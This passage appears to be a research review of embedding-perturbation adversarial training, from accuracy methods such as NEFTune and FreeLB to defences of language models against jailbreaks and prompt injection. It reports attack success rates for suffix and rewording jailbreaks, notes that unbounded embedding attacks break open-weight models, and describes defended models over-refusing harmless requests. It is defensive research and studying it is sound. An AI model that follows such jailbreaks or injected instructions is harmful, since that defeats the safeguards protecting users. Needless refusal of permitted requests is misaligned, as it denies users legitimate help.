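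Jain and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a set of instructions called Alpaca. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred its answers to those of an older reference model 29.79% of the time without noise and 64.69% with it. On three other instruction sets, the gain was 8 to 9 percentage points. These gains measure preference rather than accuracy, and scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed the same. The models trained with noise also wrote longer answers, which judges tend to prefer, although Jain and colleagues maintain that length alone cannot explain the improvement. They give more direct evidence that noise reduces overfitting, since the model trained with it had a higher loss on its training data and a slightly lower loss on a different instruction set.

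### The case for the adversarial direction when data are scarce

In *Small Data, Big Noise* (June 2026), Cohen, Simai and Shaham argued the opposite. They repeat the geometric argument against random noise and apply it to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, in which the pre-trained weights stay frozen and only a small number of parameters, often newly added ones, learn the task. Their method takes one gradient step, which moves every entry of the embeddings by the same tiny amount, and trains on the result. They compared it with NEFTune on models fine-tuned with a few hundred to a thousand examples, and tested on clean text and on text with typing errors or missing words. Two of the comparisons, on question answering (SQuAD, percentage of exact matches) and on relations between pairs of words (BLESS, accuracy), gave these results:

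| Test | Training examples | No perturbation | NEFTune | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, clean | 500 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 57.8 |
| SQuAD, words deleted | 500 | 49.3 | 48.9 | 51.7 |
| BLESS, clean | 1,000 | 89.8 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| BLESS, characters deleted | 1,000 | 60.7 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| BLESS, characters doubled | 1,000 | 68.5 | 69.4 | 68.7 |

The adversarial direction is clearly better than random noise on SQuAD. On BLESS, NEFTune is slightly ahead when the text has character errors, but the gap is smaller than the spread between runs. Cohen and colleagues explain that a single wrong character can break a word into several unfamiliar tokens, whose embeddings lie far outside the small region that the perturbations cover. On Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank, they report that the adversarial direction scored 3 to 8 points higher than both NEFTune and unperturbed training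 when each test question contained one error.

In their results, adversarial training helped much more on Banking77 when data was scarce. With 5% of the training set, it raised the accuracy of BERT-base, fine-tuned with LoRA (a common parameter-efficient method), from 36.3% to 43.3%. With the full set, accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 91.8%. On IMDB, however, the gain was about 0.6 points with both 5% of the reviews and all of them. A newer model is also not always a better classifier. Even when trained adversarially on every labelled IMDB review, BERT-base had 11.1% error, nearly twice that of the 2016 LSTM.

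Two of their findings limit the case for adversarial training. On a small subset of Banking77, it raised accuracy by 23.6 points with LoRA but by only 1.3 points when they fine-tuned all of the model's weights, as Zhu and Aghajanyan did. The gain also depends on the size of the perturbation. With 1,000 Banking77 examples, LoRA reached 66.4% accuracy without perturbation, 72.9% with the best limit on perturbation size, and 63.0% with a limit ten times larger.

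For models that generate text, it is even less clear whether adversarial perturbations work better than random noise. Cohen and colleagues found embedding perturbations less effective for these models and switched to rewriting the training texts. In their tests with 200 training examples, FreeLB, which is adversarial, did worse than NEFTune, which adds random noise, on SQuAD (57.0 against 59.7, with a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model) but much better on questions about tweets (76.6 against 69.3, with LLaMA-2-7B).

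When two methods are equally accurate, the computation they require can determine which one is used. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, built a system that judges whether syllogisms are valid. On the English task with irrelevant premises, a version with FreeLB and a version that used a KL penalty to keep the output the same when a syllogism was reworded both had 99.47% accuracy. That corresponds to one mistake in 190, so the test could hardly have shown a difference between them. The team dropped FreeLB when they moved to a larger model because it needs several forward passes per input.

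These experiments disagree partly because they compare different things. The 2016 control changed the perturbation but kept the same loss. R3F was compared with published scores from methods that used other losses and other ways of choosing which run to report. Cohen and colleagues did not test R3F. They compared their method with NEFTune, which trains on noisy embeddings but lacks the penalty on output changes that R3F relies on. A direct trial would run R3F and virtual adversarial training on the same small labelled set and the same unlabelled text, with the perturbation size tuned separately for each.

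## From improving accuracy to defending language models

### Embedding attackers and text attackers

Miyato and colleagues wrote that their method was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. For example, a spammer controls the words of a message but not the vectors that the spam filter computes from them.

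Three years later, Zhu and colleagues called the embedding adversary in FreeLB "strictly stronger" than a text-based one, because it can change embeddings in ways that no edit to a text can. If every attack on text were also a possible attack on embeddings, a model that withstood all embedding attacks would also withstand all text attacks. FreeLB was designed to improve accuracy, so nothing in the paper depended on the claim, but a defence built on embedding perturbations would depend on it heavily.

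The claim is true of word substitutions if the perturbation can have any length, because adding the difference between their embeddings turns "never" into "always". But Zhu and colleagues also keep the perturbation small to preserve the text's meaning, which rules out most substitutions. In the 2016 IMDB classifier, a normalized embedding has a typical length of 16, so two unrelated embeddings are typically about 23 apart (16 × √2). With ε = 5, a perturbation applied entirely to one word covers less than a quarter of that distance. Near neighbours such as "good" and "bad" may be closer, but an attacker can use distant words and replace many at once.

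An attacker can also add text, which even an unlimited embedding perturbation cannot do because it only shifts the embeddings already in the document. Robustness to small embedding perturbations therefore does not imply robustness to text attacks, and only experiments can show whether the first leads to the second.

In *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) tried to restore the connection between perturbations and real words. They considered the loss of this connection the main drawback of Miyato's method, since researchers want adversarial examples they can read. Their method builds each word's perturbation from unit vectors that point from the word towards its ten nearest neighbours, and one gradient step determines the weight of each direction. A shift from "good" towards "great" can then be read as replacing one word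 with the other. They report that this maintained or improved accuracy. However, the method restricts only the direction of a perturbation, so the perturbed vector usually stops short of any neighbour or falls between several, and the classifier still trains on vectors that match no word.

### Continuous adversarial training

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. One defence is to train the model on jailbreaks, but finding them is slow. Text cannot change in small steps, so a search has to try many candidates. R2D2, an earlier method of this kind, needs 2,570 passes through the model to compute one adversarial prompt.

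*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether embedding perturbations could replace these text attacks during training. Its method, continuous adversarial training, uses harmful prompts. Each prompt x is paired with a harmful response ŷ that an attacker would want and a safe response y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." Training proceeds as follows.

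1. Look up the embeddings E(x) of the prompt's tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. Compute the gradient of log f(ŷ | E(x) + δ), where f is the probability the model assigns to a response and δ is the perturbation. Move every entry of δ by a fixed step α in the direction that makes the harmful response more probable. Keep each token's share of δ within length ε. Repeat this ten times.
3. Compute the adversarial loss, −log f(y | E(x) + δ) + log f(ŷ | E(x) + δ). It falls when the refusal becomes more probable or the harmful response less probable.
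4. Add the ordinary loss on unperturbed, harmless conversations, with seven of these for each harmful prompt.
5. Update the model to lower the total.

A model that refused every request would do very well in step 3, so step 4 is meant to keep the trained model useful. For the same reason, each half of the adversarial loss has a cut-off beyond which further improvement hardly counts.

| | Adversarial training in 2016 | Continuous adversarial training |
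|---|---|---|
| Aim of the perturbation | Make the correct label less probable | Make a chosen harmful response more probable |
| Gradient steps | 1 | 10 |
| Limit on length | For the whole text | For each token |
| Scale | Normalized embeddings | ε proportional to the average embedding length |
| Unperturbed training data | The same labelled texts | A separate set of harmless conversations |

The perturbation needs a target because a language model can fail to refuse in many ways, most of which produce harmless nonsense. A classifier with two labels does not need one, since lowering the probability of one label raises that of the other. Limiting the perturbation per token makes it equally strong for long and short prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues set the limit to between 5% and 30% of the average embedding length, depending on the model. They trained only small added weights on the network's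 linear layers, which apparently leaves the embedding table unchanged, so they did not need normalization to stop training from inflating the embeddings.

They also built a version called CAPO that needs no harmless conversations. It uses the original model f₀ as a reference and computes

h = log [f(y | E(x) + δ) / f₀(y | x)] − log [f(ŷ | E(x) + δ) / f₀(ŷ | x)],

which measures how far training has shifted the model's preference towards the refusal. The loss is (h − 1/(2β))², so the model gains nothing by going beyond a fixed shift, whose size the setting β determines. This keeps it closer to the original.

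Miyato's 2016 paper is linked to the work of Xhonneux and colleagues through FreeLB and SMART. Xhonneux and colleagues cite both as earlier work that perturbed embeddings during training, but do not cite Miyato's paper. Zhu and colleagues, who introduced FreeLB, do cite it and describe their formulation as analogous. Xhonneux's team computes the perturbation with a procedure from an attack on embeddings that several of its members had published in 2023.

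### What it costs and what it stops

Xhonneux and colleagues say that their methods need at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. They count about 165.6 million forward and backward passes for R2D2's whole training run, 552,960 for CAPO (about 299 times fewer) and 234,000 for the version with harmless conversations (about 708 times fewer). Part of the reduction comes from training on fewer harmful prompts. For a single adversarial prompt, their methods take ten steps, or 20 passes, and R2D2 takes about 128 times as many passes.

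To measure robustness, they ran text attacks on 40 harmful requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. The table shows the success rates of two attacks, one that adds a suffix to the request and one that rewords it. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", that the model answered.

| Model | Training | Suffix attack | Rewording attack | Harmless requests answered |
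|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | None added | 70% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B | Continuous | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini | None added | 25% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini | Continuous | 5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | None added | 87.5% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | Continuous | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% |

Robustness to embedding perturbations carried over to text, but unevenly. Continuous adversarial training stopped most suffix attacks, even though a suffix adds tokens, which the training perturbations did not. It did nothing against rewording attacks on Phi-3-Mini and little against those on Mistral-7B. Distance in embedding space can't explain the difference between the two kinds of attack, because both go far beyond the perturbations used in training. The choice of loss also matters, since CAPO stopped both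 kinds on Phi-3-Mini.

The model trained with R2D2 resisted the suffix attack completely but did worse on harmless requests, answering only 42.5% of them. Xhonneux and colleagues attribute this to the harmful training prompts, which are mostly commands with similar grammar. A model can learn to refuse requests for their grammar as well as their content, and they saw signs of this in their own models too.

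A control without perturbations supports their main claim. They trained Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with CAPO's loss on unperturbed prompts, and out of 40 requests, the suffix attack succeeded on one fewer for Gemma and one more for Phi-3-Mini. Training on the harmful prompts and refusals alone therefore gave no protection. They did not repeat the 2016 control with random noise, so it is unclear how much of the protection depends on the direction of the perturbation.

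The method may also work with fewer than ten steps. With one step of size ε, CAPO lowered the suffix attack's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for ten steps. That difference is only four requests, and the one-step model lost slightly more on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this variant on one model against one attack.

They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under the suffix attack, and suggest that embedding attacks, which need less compute, could be used in place of the suffix attack. They don't state how many models they compared, but the p-value of 0.0075 suggests there were four, all variants of Gemma trained with CAPO. In the usual two-sided test, four data points give a p-value of exactly 1 − r, so r would be 0.9925, which rounds to 0.99. Three points would give a p-value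 above 0.06, and five would give about 0.002 or less. Four models are too few to show that the correlation would hold for other models or other attacks.

Attackers can reach the embedding layer of every model in these experiments, contrary to Miyato's assumption. The weights are public, so anyone can download a model and feed it any vectors they like. Continuous adversarial training does not protect against this. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation's length, the embedding attack broke every model they had trained. The method can help only if attackers are limited to entering text, as they are when a company runs the model on its own servers.

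### A theorem about a simpler model

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, looked for a mathematical reason why the robustness carries over. They studied linear transformers, simplified networks that are easier to analyse than real language models. Each prompt contains N worked examples of a linear rule, followed by a new input whose answer the model has to predict. During training, an adversary shifts the embedding of each example by up to ε. At test time, the adversary instead shifts the last M examples themselves, before the model embeds them, by up to ρ each. Fu and Wang prove that the trained model's expected error under the worst such attack is at most

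O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σᵢ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1).

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The O notation omits constants. The formula means that training against larger perturbations of the embeddings lowers an upper bound on the damage an attack on the inputs can do.

Lowering the upper bound does not guarantee a lower error, and the O(1) term remains however large ε becomes. The proof also replaces the training loss with a simpler one that is never smaller. More importantly for text, the theorem's inputs are vectors of real numbers, which can change slightly. It therefore does not account for the gap between one word and another, which is why the carry-over is surprising.

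The formulas also imply that if the embedding matrix stays fixed while ε grows, the trained model's prediction shrinks towards zero whatever the prompt contains. Such a model is hard to manipulate but useless, because its examples barely affect its prediction. If training instead multiplies the embedding matrix by a large number, ε⁴ becomes negligible beside σ_min⁴ and the bound hardly depends on ε. Miyato and colleagues had normalized the embeddings to prevent training from offsetting the perturbations in this way.

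Fu and Wang also trained six real language models and measured their robustness and usefulness. On Vicuna-7B, continuous adversarial training cut the success rate of a suffix attack from 84.6% to 12.6%. But the model's win rate, the share of its answers that a judge model preferred to those of an older reference model, fell from 76.9% to 36.7%. Mistral-7B's win rate fell even more, from 91.0% to 15.8%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack's success rate fell from 71.2% to 20.6%, while the win rate fell only from 91.1% to 77.1%.

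These losses look much worse than those in the 2024 paper by Xhonneux and colleagues, where scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by less than 4 points. But the settings and measures differ. They warn that such tests usually leave out the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a conversation, so the results can miss a model's tendency to refuse. With that formatting added, their trained version of Zephyr-7B refused 217 of 5,700 multiple-choice questions, while the original refused none.

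Based on the theorem, Fu and Wang added a penalty that makes the singular values of the embedding matrix more equal. On Vicuna-7B, this version had a win rate of 65.1%, and the attack succeeded 16.4% of the time. It's unclear how much the penalty contributed to these results, because Fu and Wang also reduced the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which by itself should make a model less likely to refuse. Changing the strength of the penalty also had no consistent effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, the new version was less useful than the old one, with a win rate of 29.7% against 45.7%.

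In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) left the perturbations unchanged but gave more weight to the prompts on which the model does worst. This lowered the average success rate of four types of attack on Mistral-7B from 10.0% to 5.6%. One of their Llama-3-8B models resisted every attack but answered only 65% of harmless requests.

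### Embedding perturbations against prompt injection

In a prompt injection, the user is honest and the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) considered embedding perturbations as a way to train models against these attacks with little compute, but found that the perturbations did not help.

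They started from an existing defence that trains Llama-3.1-8B on fixed text injections to prefer the answer that ignores them. In the embedding versions, they inserted ten trainable vectors into or after each injection and adjusted them for five or ten gradient steps to make the model more likely to follow the injection. Three ways of placing the vectors and two step counts gave six configurations. Injections succeeded 98.1% of the time against the undefended model, 1.8% after training on fixed text, and between 2.2% and 7.0% after training with the embedding versions.

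Ten steps gave better security than five wherever the vectors were placed, but made the models less useful. Of the two configurations that reached 2.2%, one scored 25.9% and the other 38.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The model trained on fixed text scored 46.7%.

This is limited evidence against embedding perturbations. Chen and colleagues tried them on only one model, and they inserted new vectors, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues shifted the embeddings of existing words. They also scored all six configurations only on fixed injections, which resemble those used to train the text-trained model. That model failed 85% to 95% of the time against attacks that adapt to the model. Chen and colleagues did not run those attacks on the embedding versions, so it is unknown whether they would have done better.

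Chen and colleagues then trained the model on text injections that another language model kept improving during training. Combined with a new loss, this reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks to between 7% and 12% while barely changing the model's usefulness. The run took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, so a well-equipped laboratory now has enough compute to train a model of this size on text attacks. They chose text partly because of the earlier poor results and partly because the attackers they want to stop can supply words but not embeddings. Miyato and colleagues had given the second reason in 2016.
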